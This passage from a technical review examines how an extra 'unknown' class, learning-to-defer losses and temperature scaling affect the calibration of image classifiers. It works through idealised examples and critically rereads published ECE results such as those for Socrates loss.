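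Rashid and colleagues prove that with this logit, confidence in a known class can't approach one as an input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition, they also prove that "unknown" eventually becomes the top prediction for almost any input.

They tested this with random noise images with pixel values multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, PreLoad accepted none of these inputs on any of five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the plain network and Outlier Exposure accepted all of them. An ordinary unknown class accepted 20% on average with an error of 20 points, which would be the result if one of five runs accepted everything and the others accepted nothing. So whether an ordinary unknown class covers distant inputs seems to depend on chance.

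Real photographs can't be so far away, because their pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. Squaring the features may even hurt, because the unknown logit is lowest when the feature vector is zero, and unfamiliar pictures tend to produce short feature vectors, as Dhamija and colleagues found with digits. PreLoad therefore still trains on 300,000 real outliers. On realistic test outliers it did about as well as an ordinary extra class. It accepted 6.0% of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary class, and 25.9% compared with 27.5% on CIFAR-100.

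Rashid and colleagues also measured calibration on the known classes, which makes theirs one of the few tests of how an extra class trained on real outliers affects ECE:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (points) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 94.9 | 10.6 | 77.3 | 13.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.5 | 6.1 | 77.1 | 13.1 |
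| Ordinary extra class | 92.8 | 15.2 | 73.6 | 8.6 |
| PreLoad | 93.5 | 11.9 | 71.9 | 9.8 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 94.5 | 8.1 | 76.8 | 11.1 |

Training a network from scratch with either kind of extra class made calibration worse on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100, and reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning an already trained network with PreLoad modestly improved calibration on both datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

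The ECE values look odd. If a network is right 94.9% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 5.1 points to its ECE. An ECE of 10.6 would mean either that the plain network was substantially underconfident on many images, which is unusual for this kind of training, or that the calculation differed from the standard one. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the numbers are not comparable with those for EOW-Softmax.

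When Rashid and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images, the ECE of the plain network rose the most, followed by that of the ordinary extra class. The extra class's ECE may have risen because corrupted pictures of cats look like outliers, so the unknown class takes probability from an answer that is still right. Outlier Exposure did best on this test. On rotated digits, fine-tuned PreLoad had the lowest ECE at angles beyond 30 degrees.

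### Outliers close to the known classes

The three methods affect the network's behavior in different regions. EOW-Softmax, as printed, searches for feature vectors that the current network classifies as a known class. OpenMix fills the space between known images and real outliers. PreLoad generates no outliers, but its logit determines the network's output at extreme distances. Most newer work concentrates on the borders of the known classes, where outliers are hardest to detect.

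VOS, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the feature vectors of each known class. It then draws new vectors from these distributions and keeps only the very unlikely ones, which lie at the edge of a class. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) places its vectors in the gaps between classes and trains a network with no "unknown" output to make them unlikely under every known class. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) starts from the average training vector and moves in a chosen direction until an unusualness score reaches a target value. It uses "calibration" to mean fitting the distribution of these scores, not making confidence match accuracy.

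*BootOOD* (2025) generates outliers from the features of the training images. It argues that even carefully chosen real outliers may miss the fine distinctions that matter in a task, and that training the main classifier to accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce accuracy. Rashid and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this loss of accuracy, but Bitterwolf and colleagues saw none. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps real outliers but blends their logits with those of known images, and trains the network to give similar logits when the images themselves are blended. All of these methods aim to detect outliers.

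*Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) presents DEBO, the nearest successor to EOW-Softmax. DEBO gives the network K extra outputs instead of one. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 45.2% of outliers with one extra output, 33.7% with K and 43.4% with 2K. The number of outputs made little difference on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. DEBO also trains on a set of outlier images instead of SGLD samples, which take extra time and computation to generate.

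DEBO's experiments allow a rough comparison between generated and collected outliers. In one test on CIFAR-100, pictures from an image generator replaced the usual outlier set. The share of test outliers wrongly accepted rose from 33.7% to 38.9% for DEBO but fell from about 51% to 42% for Outlier Exposure. If the two tests were otherwise alike, generated pictures can match or beat collected ones for some methods. However, image generators learn from large collections of real photographs, so these outliers still depend on real data.

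## Which number is the confidence once there is an unknown class?

A network with an unknown class can report its confidence as the raw probability of the top known class, or it can renormalise that probability by dividing it by 1 − p_u, where p_u is the probability of the unknown class. Renormalising gives the same result as applying the softmax to the known logits alone.

For the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.2 for unknown, the two readings differ by 12.5 points. This difference is as large as the calibration error of many ordinary networks, so it matters which number a paper uses, and the right choice depends on the loss.

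### What each loss makes the network report

Suppose the training data contain an unlimited number of photographs that the network cannot tell apart. Of these, 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. A calibrated classifier should predict "cat" with confidence 0.7. Plain cross-entropy is lowest when the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog, 0.1 to fox and 0 to the unknown class.

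If the average loss has the form −(w_1 log p_1 + w_2 log p_2 + …) with positive weights w, it is lowest when each probability equals its weight divided by the sum of the weights. This result is enough to work out several of the other cases.

With labelled outliers, the weights are the frequencies of the labels, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formulas. If 20% of the photographs that look like this are outliers, the network should report 0.56 for cat, 0.16 for dog, 0.08 for fox and 0.20 for unknown. Renormalising over the three known classes gives 0.7 for cat. The raw 0.56 is correct for a stream of inputs with the same share of outliers, where "cat" is right 56% of the time. In a test set of known classes only, "cat" is right 70% of the time, so the renormalised value is correct and the raw confidence is 14 points too low.

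The Deep Abstaining Classifier (DAC) takes one more step. Its average loss is

(1 − p_u) × C + α log( 1 / (1 − p_u) )

where C is the cross-entropy of the renormalised probabilities. Whatever p_u is, C is lowest when the renormalised probabilities are the true ones, and its value is then their entropy H, which is 0.80 for this photograph. Setting the derivative with respect to p_u to zero gives 1 − p_u = α / H, so

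p_u = max(0, 1 − α / H)

The network abstains only if the entropy exceeds the penalty α. With α = 0.4, the unknown class gets p_u = 0.50 and the known classes get 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The renormalised confidence is again 0.7, but the raw confidence is 0.35, and "unknown" is now the largest output.

No simple correction of the DAC's raw confidence would work for every image. Another photograph might show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. "Cat" is right equally often for both photographs, but the second has a lower entropy, 0.61, so its raw confidence is 0.46 instead of 0.35.

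### Deep Gamblers: neither reading works

At the minimum of the Deep Gamblers loss, the probabilities are the bets an ideal gambler would make. Liu and colleagues point out that these bets follow from the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard rules for finding an optimum under constraints. With a payoff of o = 2, the gambler bets 0.4 on "cat" and nothing on "dog" or "fox", and keeps 0.6 in reserve.

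To check this, we can move a little money and see whether the average loss falls. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum p_y + p_u / 2, and this sum is 0.7 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.3 otherwise. If we move a small amount ε from the reserve to "cat", the sum rises by ε / 2 for cats and falls by ε / 2 for the rest. The average logarithm rises by 0.7 × (ε / 2) / 0.7 and falls by 0.3 × (ε / 2) / 0.3, and these cancel. If we move ε to "dog" instead, the average logarithm rises by only 0.2 × (ε / 2) / 0.3 and falls by ε / 2 + 0.1 × (ε / 2) / 0.3, so the gambler is worse off.

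The raw confidence is therefore 0.4 and the renormalised confidence is 1.0. Renormalising would give 1.0 for any photograph whose most likely class has a true probability above 0.5, even 0.51. Only p_cat + p_u / o recovers the 0.7. This formula is valid only for classes that receive a bet. For "dog", which receives none, it gives 0.3 instead of 0.2. If no class has a probability above 0.5, all the money stays in reserve and the formula returns 0.5 for every class.

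Under the threshold-free rule from *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, the network answers "cat" because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 is greater than 0.6, even though "unknown" has the largest output. With o = 2, the rule amounts to answering whenever the true probability of the top class is above two-thirds. Taking the largest of the K + 1 outputs would require that probability to be above three-quarters.

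### Self-Adaptive Training: the target must stand still

If the adaptive target t in Huang and colleagues' loss stayed at 0.9 for every image, the loss would weight each real class by 0.9 times its true probability and the unknown class by 0.1. With true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the network would output 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, plus 0.10 for unknown. Dividing the first three outputs by their sum, 0.9, would recover the true probabilities.

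In reality, t moves 1% of the way each epoch towards the probability the network gives the image's own label. If the network reaches the minimum for the current targets in every epoch, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7t, so the target for photographs labelled "cat" shrinks by 0.3% per epoch. The targets for those labelled "dog" and "fox" shrink by 0.8% and 0.9%.

After 300 epochs, the three targets have fallen from 1 to 0.41, 0.09 and 0.07. The network's outputs are 0.28 for cat, 0.02 for dog, 0.01 for fox and 0.69 for unknown. The renormalised confidence in cat is now 0.92, because the targets for the less common labels have fallen faster. Real photographs are not identical, so the drift will differ in practice. Still, renormalising is exact only while all the targets are equal.

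Socrates loss also has this drift, and its focal term by itself moves the minimum away from the true probabilities. With γ = 2 and an unused unknown class, the network would output about 0.54 for "cat", and renormalising would not change that. The dynamic uncertainty penalty β is less of a problem because, if we treat it as fixed during each step, it affects only the weight on the unknown class, which renormalising removes.

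The table collects the results for the photograph whose true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The "cat" column is also the raw confidence.

| Training | Cat | Dog | Fox | Unknown | Renormalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Labelled outliers, 20% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Deep Abstaining Classifier, α = 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
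| Deep Gamblers, o = 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Self-Adaptive Training, t fixed at 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

### Where a calibration gain can come from

Wherever renormalising recovers the true probabilities, minimising plain cross-entropy would recover them too. Any calibration gain in experiments must therefore come from how training behaves with limited data and time.

For the DAC and Deep Gamblers, p_u adds no information in the ideal case, because it is a function of the true class probabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own rejection score. With labelled outliers, p_u does add information, because the K class probabilities alone don't determine how likely an input is to be an outlier.

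In a real training set, each photograph usually appears with one label, and a large network can fit every label separately. The entropy for each training image is then zero, so Thulasidasan and colleagues' loss has its minimum at p_u = 0 and a confidence of 1 for any positive α. A DAC trained for long enough therefore tends toward the same overconfidence as an ordinary network.

With Self-Adaptive Training and a target fixed at 0.9, the raw confidence on a memorised image stops at 0.9, while the renormalised confidence can still reach 1. Using raw confidence might therefore give a lower ECE for an overconfident network simply because the unknown class receives a tenth of the probability in every answer.

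### Abstaining at a fixed cost

In the ideal case, we can also work out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. The expected loss from naming the most likely class is 1 minus its probability, so the classifier should abstain when that probability is below 1 − c, which is known as Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the classifier should abstain on our photograph.

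*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) traces the practice of abstaining below a confidence threshold to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Thresholding requires good probabilities for the known classes but no unknown class. The paper also cites an argument that thresholding is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is ideal, which is a reason to train the decision to abstain together with the classifier.

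To obtain a loss for this, Mao and colleagues rewrite the cost of a decision as

[answer is not the label] + (1 − c) × [answer is not "unknown"] + c − 1

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A right answer gives 0 + (1 − c) + c − 1 = 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives 1 + 0 + c − 1 = c, as it should. The constant c − 1 has no effect on training. Replacing each bracket with a cross-entropy term gives

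L = −log p_y − (1 − c) log p_u

The weights now add up to 2 − c. With c = 0.2, the network should output 0.39 for cat, 0.11 for dog, 0.06 for fox and 0.44 for unknown. Since 0.44 is greater than 0.39, taking the largest output makes the network abstain, as Chow's rule does. Renormalising over the known classes gives 0.7 for cat again.

The unknown probability at this minimum is (1 − c) / (2 − c), which does not depend on the image. It would be 0.44 for both a perfectly clear photograph of a cat and a blurry image. The unknown class is therefore a threshold here, on the same scale as the class probabilities, rather than a measure of uncertainty, and a high p_u alone gives no information about the photograph.

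### What went wrong when networks learned to defer

Misreading an extra output has already caused problems in a related field called learning to defer, where the network can pass an image to a human expert whose accuracy varies from image to image. The training data include both the label and the expert's answer for each image. Here Chow's rule is to defer if the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best answer.

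Mozannar and Sontag proposed a loss for this in 2020. It gives the network an extra output p_u, which here means "defer", and adds a reward for using that output whenever the expert was right:

L = −log p_y − [expert is right] × log p_u

If the expert is right with probability e, the weights are the true class probabilities and e, which sum to 1 + e. At the minimum, p_u is therefore e / (1 + e). For our photograph and an expert who is right 90% of the time, the network should assign 0.37 to cat and 0.47 to deferring. It correctly defers, but to get the expert's accuracy from 0.47 we have to compute p_u / (1 − p_u), which gives 0.9.

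*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed that this estimate can exceed one. A perfect expert corresponds to a p_u of 0.5, but the softmax can output a higher value. The formula also magnifies errors when p_u is near 0.5. If p_u rises from 0.47 to 0.52, the estimated accuracy rises from 0.89 to an impossible 1.08.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and did no better than chance on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above one for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at one, the estimate's ECE was 7.58 points.

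In another test, the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. Reading p_u directly as the expert's accuracy gave an ECE of 37.15 points, compared with 3.32 for the correct formula. Most of that error would remain even with ideal training, because the network would output 0.5 on the 70% of images where the expert is never wrong, which alone contributes 35 points.

To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. Each classifier turns its own logit g into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between zero and one. This lowered the ECE in the two tests to 3.01 and 1.68 points. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to one.

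In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved that the estimate of the expert's accuracy is unbounded for any loss of this form that treats all K + 1 outputs alike, and showed that the softmax is not the cause. The class probabilities must add up to one, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that need not be part of that sum. Reducing estimates above one to exactly one is a poor fix, because one is usually still too high.

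Their own version keeps an ordinary softmax for the K classes and computes the expert's accuracy as

exp(z_u) / [exp(z_u) + sum of exp(z_k) over all known classes except the top one]

where z_u is the logit of the extra output. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, "cat" gets 0.67, as before. If z_u is also 2, the expert's estimated accuracy is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), which is again 0.67. Leaving out the top class thus makes the two probabilities equal exactly when the two logits are, so the network can still decide by picking the largest logit.

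Cao and colleagues compared the three approaches by the ECE of the estimated expert accuracy, in percentage points. They simulated the experts for CIFAR-100 and used answers from real people as the basis for the experts for ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 classes.

| Data and expert | Original loss | Separate classifiers | Modified softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% right on 20 classes | 4.86 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
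| CIFAR-100, 94% right on 60 classes | 11.10 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% right on 60 classes | 18.70 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| ImageNet-16H | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 |

The repairs make little difference when the expert knows only 20 of the 100 classes, probably because p_u is then low for most images. They matter more when the expert is useful more often. With the expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 classes, the original loss also made the network defer on about 60% of images. With the modified softmax, it deferred on only 15%, and the overall error rate was nearly the same.

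These figures measure the expert's accuracy, not the classifier's confidence, so they can't be used to judge whether an unknown class calibrates known classes. But they show how much error a wrong reading can cause, even in a well-trained network.

### What a paper needs to report

Besides choosing between raw and renormalised confidence, researchers have to decide what to do when "unknown" is the largest output. They can treat it as the answer, which is always wrong on a test set of known classes, or ignore it and take the known class with the largest output. The table shows the ECE that each choice would produce on a test set like ours, which contains only known-class photographs, if the networks had reached their minimum.

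| Training | "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer, raw confidence | Best known class, raw confidence | Best known class, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outliers, 20% | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Deep Abstaining Classifier, α = 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Deep Gamblers, o = 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Self-Adaptive Training, t fixed at 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Accuracy also depends on how "unknown" answers are scored. With the same outputs, the DAC and Deep Gamblers networks score 0% if "unknown" counts as a wrong answer and 70% if it doesn't. Researchers could also leave out the images that the network labels "unknown", but they would then be measuring selective classification and would have to report the coverage.

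In the Socrates loss paper, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues define accuracy and ECE in terms of an image's predicted class and its confidence, but they do not specify whether the predicted class can be "unknown" or whether the confidence is renormalised. This matters in practice because "unknown" became the top output increasingly often as training with this loss went on. Their code, which extends the code for Self-Adaptive Training, is public, so other researchers can check which convention it follows.

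In their results for Self-Adaptive Training with the 16-layer VGG on CIFAR-100, validation accuracy fell from 71.8% at epoch 200, when the target began to move, to 66.1% by epoch 250. The network may have become worse at telling the classes apart. But accuracy would also fall if the network still ranked the known classes correctly but scored "unknown" above them on some images, and the evaluation counted those images as errors.

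That convention could also have contributed to the jump in ECE that inspired Socrates loss, since each such image would add a gap as large as its p_u. It can't fully explain the jump, because by epoch 250 the ECE was 11.8 points, close to the 12.1 at the switch. Recomputing both metrics from the known logits alone would separate a real loss of calibration from an effect of the scoring.

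## How large are the gains, and does temperature scaling do as well?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested Socrates loss on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, which contains photographs of 101 dishes. They trained a 16-layer VGG on the first three datasets, a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a 34-layer ResNet on Food-101. Each network was trained from scratch for 300 epochs. They measured results on test images after the last epoch and averaged them over five runs.

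The experiments compared Socrates loss with six other training methods, including Self-Adaptive Training and focal loss. FLSD is a version of focal loss that chooses γ separately for each image. Brier loss penalises the squared difference between the probabilities and the label. Meta-calibration tunes part of the training to reduce a smoothed version of the ECE. CCL-SC was designed for selective classification and, partway through training, adds a second loss that compares images with one another.

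The table gives the ECE in percentage points, with accuracy in per cent in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SVHN, VGG-16 | Food-101, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates loss | 4.39 (88.42) | 2.49 (97.25) | 0.81 (77.72) | 3.45 (71.26) | 2.86 (77.39) |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 9.00 (88.29) | 0.60 (97.21) | 80.98 (13.54) | 12.23 (66.14) | 8.60 (75.41) |
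| CCL-SC | 9.57 (87.92) | 0.57 (19.59) | 6.61 (73.61) | 11.91 (72.41) | 10.40 (77.85) |
| Focal loss | 6.27 (88.31) | 4.77 (66.08) | 0.83 (72.20) | 7.48 (71.93) | 6.49 (76.62) |
| FLSD | 6.29 (88.16) | 2.31 (81.62) | 3.27 (74.91) | 5.36 (70.15) | 4.15 (77.05) |
| Brier loss | 7.21 (87.67) | 1.32 (97.31) | 3.08 (78.31) | 6.47 (53.87) | 4.33 (74.31) |
| Meta-calibration | 9.34 (87.53) | 2.70 (35.06) | 6.75 (75.39) | 8.00 (68.08) | 13.51 (74.55) |
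| Plain cross-entropy | 9.09 (88.46) | 1.58 (97.19) | 7.28 (78.34) | 13.17 (72.06) | 10.17 (77.79) |
| Plain, then temperature scaling | 4.67 (88.52) | 1.57 (97.20) | 2.26 (78.38) | 3.03 (72.10) | 2.90 (77.59) |
| Socrates, then temperature scaling | 8.32 (88.40) | 6.91 (97.24) | 7.34 (77.68) | 9.41 (71.31) | 7.19 (77.44) |

### Comparison with other training methods

On every dataset except SVHN, Socrates loss has the lowest ECE of the seven specialised training methods. On CIFAR-100 with the VGG, its ECE is 3.45 points, less than half that of focal loss and less than a third that of Self-Adaptive Training. Compared with plain cross-entropy, it reduces calibration error by about half on CIFAR-10 and by 72% to 89% on CIFAR-100 and Food-101. Accuracy falls by at most 0.8 points.

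On SVHN, networks trained with Socrates loss are worse calibrated than those trained with Self-Adaptive Training, Brier loss or plain cross-entropy, at about the same accuracy. A network trained with cross-entropy that is right 97.2% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2.8 points on average, so there was little overconfidence to correct. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that their method made networks overconfident only on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it lowered confidence too far on SVHN.

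Some entries for the other methods average networks that learned the task with networks that did not. All five CCL-SC runs on SVHN had an accuracy of 19.59%, the share of the most common digit in the test set, so these networks evidently gave every picture the same answer. We can work out from the means and standard deviations that four of the five meta-calibration runs, two of the focal-loss runs and one of the FLSD runs failed in the same way. The remaining runs reached about 97%. Socrates loss had no such failures on any of these datasets, which is an advantage in itself, although plain cross-entropy had none either.

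The failed CCL-SC networks have the lowest ECE on SVHN because a network that always gives the same answer with a confidence of about 0.2 is well calibrated. To avoid favouring such uninformative networks, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) chooses settings by cross-entropy on validation images, which gets worse when a network loses information about the classes.

Self-Adaptive Training failed differently on Food-101. Its accuracy averaged 13.54% with a standard deviation of 30.28 points, which is exactly what one run at 67.7% and four at zero would give. The test set has the same number of photographs of each dish, so a network that always named the same dish would score about 1%. The zeros suggest that four networks answered "unknown" for every photograph and that the evaluation counted those answers as wrong.

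The settings make this plausible. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used no warm-up on Food-101 and moved each target 10% of the way towards the current prediction every epoch, compared with 1% in Huang and colleagues' formula. If an untrained network gives the right dish a probability of 0.01, the target falls to about 0.36 in ten epochs, so the network learns to abstain before it has learned much about the dishes.

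If the evaluation treated Socrates networks the same way, their accuracy may be slightly understated.

### Plain training followed by temperature scaling

Temperature scaling does about as well as Socrates loss in these experiments. Averaged over the five combinations of dataset and network, plain training followed by temperature scaling has an ECE of 2.89 points and an accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 2.80 points and 82.4% for Socrates loss. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation.

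On CIFAR-100 with the VGG, temperature scaling does better on both measures, with an ECE of 3.03 and an accuracy of 72.10%. With the 110-layer ResNet, the two approaches perform equally well. Temperature scaling is better calibrated on SVHN, but Socrates loss is clearly better on Food-101, with an ECE of 0.81 compared with 2.26 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, Socrates loss has a slightly lower ECE but a higher adaptive ECE, at 6.03 compared with 5.31 for temperature scaling.

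Very small differences in the table mean little. Temperature scaling can't change which class a model ranks first, yet the accuracy of the plain 110-layer ResNet is 77.79% without it and 77.59% with it, so the two rows must come from different training runs or different test images.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that Socrates loss still outperforms cross-entropy when both are combined with post-hoc methods. Besides temperature scaling, they tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other. The next table gives the lowest ECE for each kind of training, with or without rescaling.

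| Data and network | Socrates loss, best version | Cross-entropy, best version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.60 (matrix) | 2.63 (vector) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 0.56 (matrix) | 0.71 (matrix) |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 0.81 (none) | 2.08 (vector) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2.67 (vector) | 3.03 (temperature) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.86 (none) | 2.90 (temperature) |

The paper's claim is true of this table, but only the lead on Food-101 is large. In three of the five rows, Socrates loss needs post-hoc rescaling to stay ahead, so it loses the advantage of calibrating during training. Without rescaling, it is clearly ahead of rescaled cross-entropy only on Food-101. Both columns also look better than they should because the best version was picked by its test result.

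Matrix scaling is risky with many classes. It has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and it raised the ECE above 30 points on CIFAR-100 and Food-101 for both kinds of training. Kalampalikis and colleagues also found that it failed to converge on CIFAR-100.

Earlier work had shown that temperature scaling can change the ranking of training methods. Minderer and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on corrupted images. The networks with label smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but those trained without label smoothing had the lowest afterwards. They concluded that label smoothing shifts confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the shift to data.

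A method that looks unimpressive before temperature scaling can also do well after it. Horowitz and Gal's own method, which penalises a network for giving different predictions to images with similar features, often had a mediocre ECE before scaling. But in seven of eight image and tabular settings, it had the lowest cross-entropy after scaling of all the training methods they tested. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues rescaled only Socrates loss and plain cross-entropy, so we don't know how the six competing methods would rank after scaling.

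Post-hoc methods have also performed well compared with other training losses. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) presents SMART, a refinement of temperature scaling. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, SMART lowered the ECE from 3.65 to 0.52 points, while two training methods, UWG and MDCA, reached 1.35 and 3.58.

### Held-out labels and calibrated weights

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues still argue for calibrating during training. They say post-hoc methods need extra labelled images, which may be scarce, and leave the network's weights unchanged, so the correction is lost when someone adapts the network to a new task.

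Scarce data is a concern in medicine. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) makes the same argument for training on every available scan, although it found that temperature scaling calibrated about as well as one of its own training losses.

But the Socrates experiments used held-out labels too. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues searched up to 32 combinations of γ, α and batch size for each dataset and network, generally with five training runs per combination, and chose among them by validation error and ECE. Temperature scaling needs only one trained network and fits one number. It minimises cross-entropy rather than ECE, so choosing settings partly by ECE gave Socrates loss some advantage on the metric in the table. Using fixed settings would avoid the search, but might not give the same results.

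Some other calibration methods need neither held-out images nor an unknown class. Kalampalikis and colleagues use ordinary cross-entropy but train the network's last layer with a lower learning rate than the rest. In tests with a 101-layer ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this performed about as well as their more complex calibrators. Someone still has to choose the extra learning rate.

The argument about weights needs a qualification, because a temperature can easily be built into a network by dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by T. This gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T. But people usually replace the last layer when they adapt a network to new classes, which discards the temperature. Socrates loss would have an advantage here if it also improved the calibration of what the earlier layers pass on. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say that the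 effect of starting from a calibrated network instead of an uncalibrated one remains unexplored.

### Why did temperature scaling make Socrates loss worse?

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of networks trained with Socrates loss in all five experiments, for example from 3.45 to 9.41 points on CIFAR-100 with the VGG. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed to correct overconfident networks, since most of theirs were not overconfident. However, temperature scaling can also raise confidence, and a temperature of 1 leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

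Fitting the temperature is an easy problem. If b stands for 1/T, the loss for an image with logits z and label y is

−b z_y + log[ exp(b z_1) + … + exp(b z_K) ]

*VOLTA* (2026) includes a proof that the average of this loss is strictly convex in b, so it has at most one minimum. Mattei and Loureiro note that its gradient depends on the difference between the average logit of the labelled class and the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities, so the two averages are equal at the minimum.

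The earlier cat photograph had logits 2, 1 and 0 and a confidence of 0.67. If 80% of similar photographs show cats, 15% dogs and 5% foxes, the labelled class has an average logit of 1.75, but the network's probabilities imply only 1.58. The best temperature is about 0.66, which raises the confidence to 0.79. A well-fitted temperature would therefore help an underconfident network.

The results also don't fit the paper's explanation very well. The CIFAR-10 network was overconfident, yet temperature scaling raised its ECE from 4.39 to 8.32. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained with focal loss needed a temperature of only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 for cross-entropy. Socrates loss contains the same focal term, so we would expect temperature scaling to change little.

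On SVHN, the scaled Socrates network has an ECE of 6.91 points at 97.24% accuracy. Overconfidence can account for at most 2.76 of those points, so most of the error must be underconfidence. The scaling apparently lowered the confidence of a network that was already underconfident.

The unknown class may be responsible. No validation image is labelled "unknown", so every image the network assigns to that class counts as a mistake when the temperature is fitted. If the network makes such mistakes with high confidence, raising the temperature reduces the loss on them but also lowers the network's confidence in its correct answers. The fit could then improve cross-entropy while worsening the ECE.

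Alternatively, the temperature may have been fitted poorly. If the search started from a temperature above 1 and stopped too early, it would reduce every network's confidence, which would improve the calibration of the overconfident cross-entropy networks but worsen that of the Socrates networks. A later fine-tuning experiment slightly supports this, because temperature scaling raised the ECE of a cross-entropy network with no unknown class from 1.49 to 7.60.

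Both explanations are conjectures. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures, which would help distinguish between the two. A simple check would be to compare cross-entropy on the held-out images before and after scaling, because a correct fit can't make it worse than at T = 1.

### Adding an unknown class after training

A post-hoc method can also use an unknown class. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, leave the trained classifier unchanged and feed its K logits into a small second network with K + 1 outputs. The extra output, which they call the auxiliary class, represents misclassification by the original classifier.

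The second network trains on new labelled images. With p_u as the probability of the auxiliary class, its loss is

- for an image the classifier got right, L = −log p_y − λ_1 log(1 − p_u)
- for an image the classifier got wrong, L = −λ_2 log p_u

The settings λ_1 and λ_2 control how strongly the loss discourages false alarms and missed errors. The original prediction stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. If p_c is the second network's probability for the predicted class, the reported confidence is one of two geometric means:

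1 − √[ (1 − p_c) × p_u ]  or  √[ p_c × (1 − p_u) ]

With p_c = 0.5 and p_u = 0.2, these formulas give 0.68 and 0.63. Shao and colleagues use the ECE on validation images to choose between the formulas and to choose the two settings.

The two formulas agree if the second network is the best possible one. When the classifier is right, the label is the predicted class, so this network divides all its probability between that class and the auxiliary class. Then p_c = 1 − p_u, and both formulas return p_c. This value is the true probability that the classifier is right if λ_2 = 1 + λ_1. Other settings make it too high or too low.

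Shao and colleagues tested this on images unlike the classifier's original training data. Two test sets had distortions such as rotation and zoom, mild in one and strong in the other. In a third, 30% of the images came from the other CIFAR dataset, and in a fourth, half the images had small pixel changes designed to fool the classifier. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, computed with 20 bins.

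| Classifier and test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Auxiliary class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16: mild distortion | 13.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| strong distortion | 28.2 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
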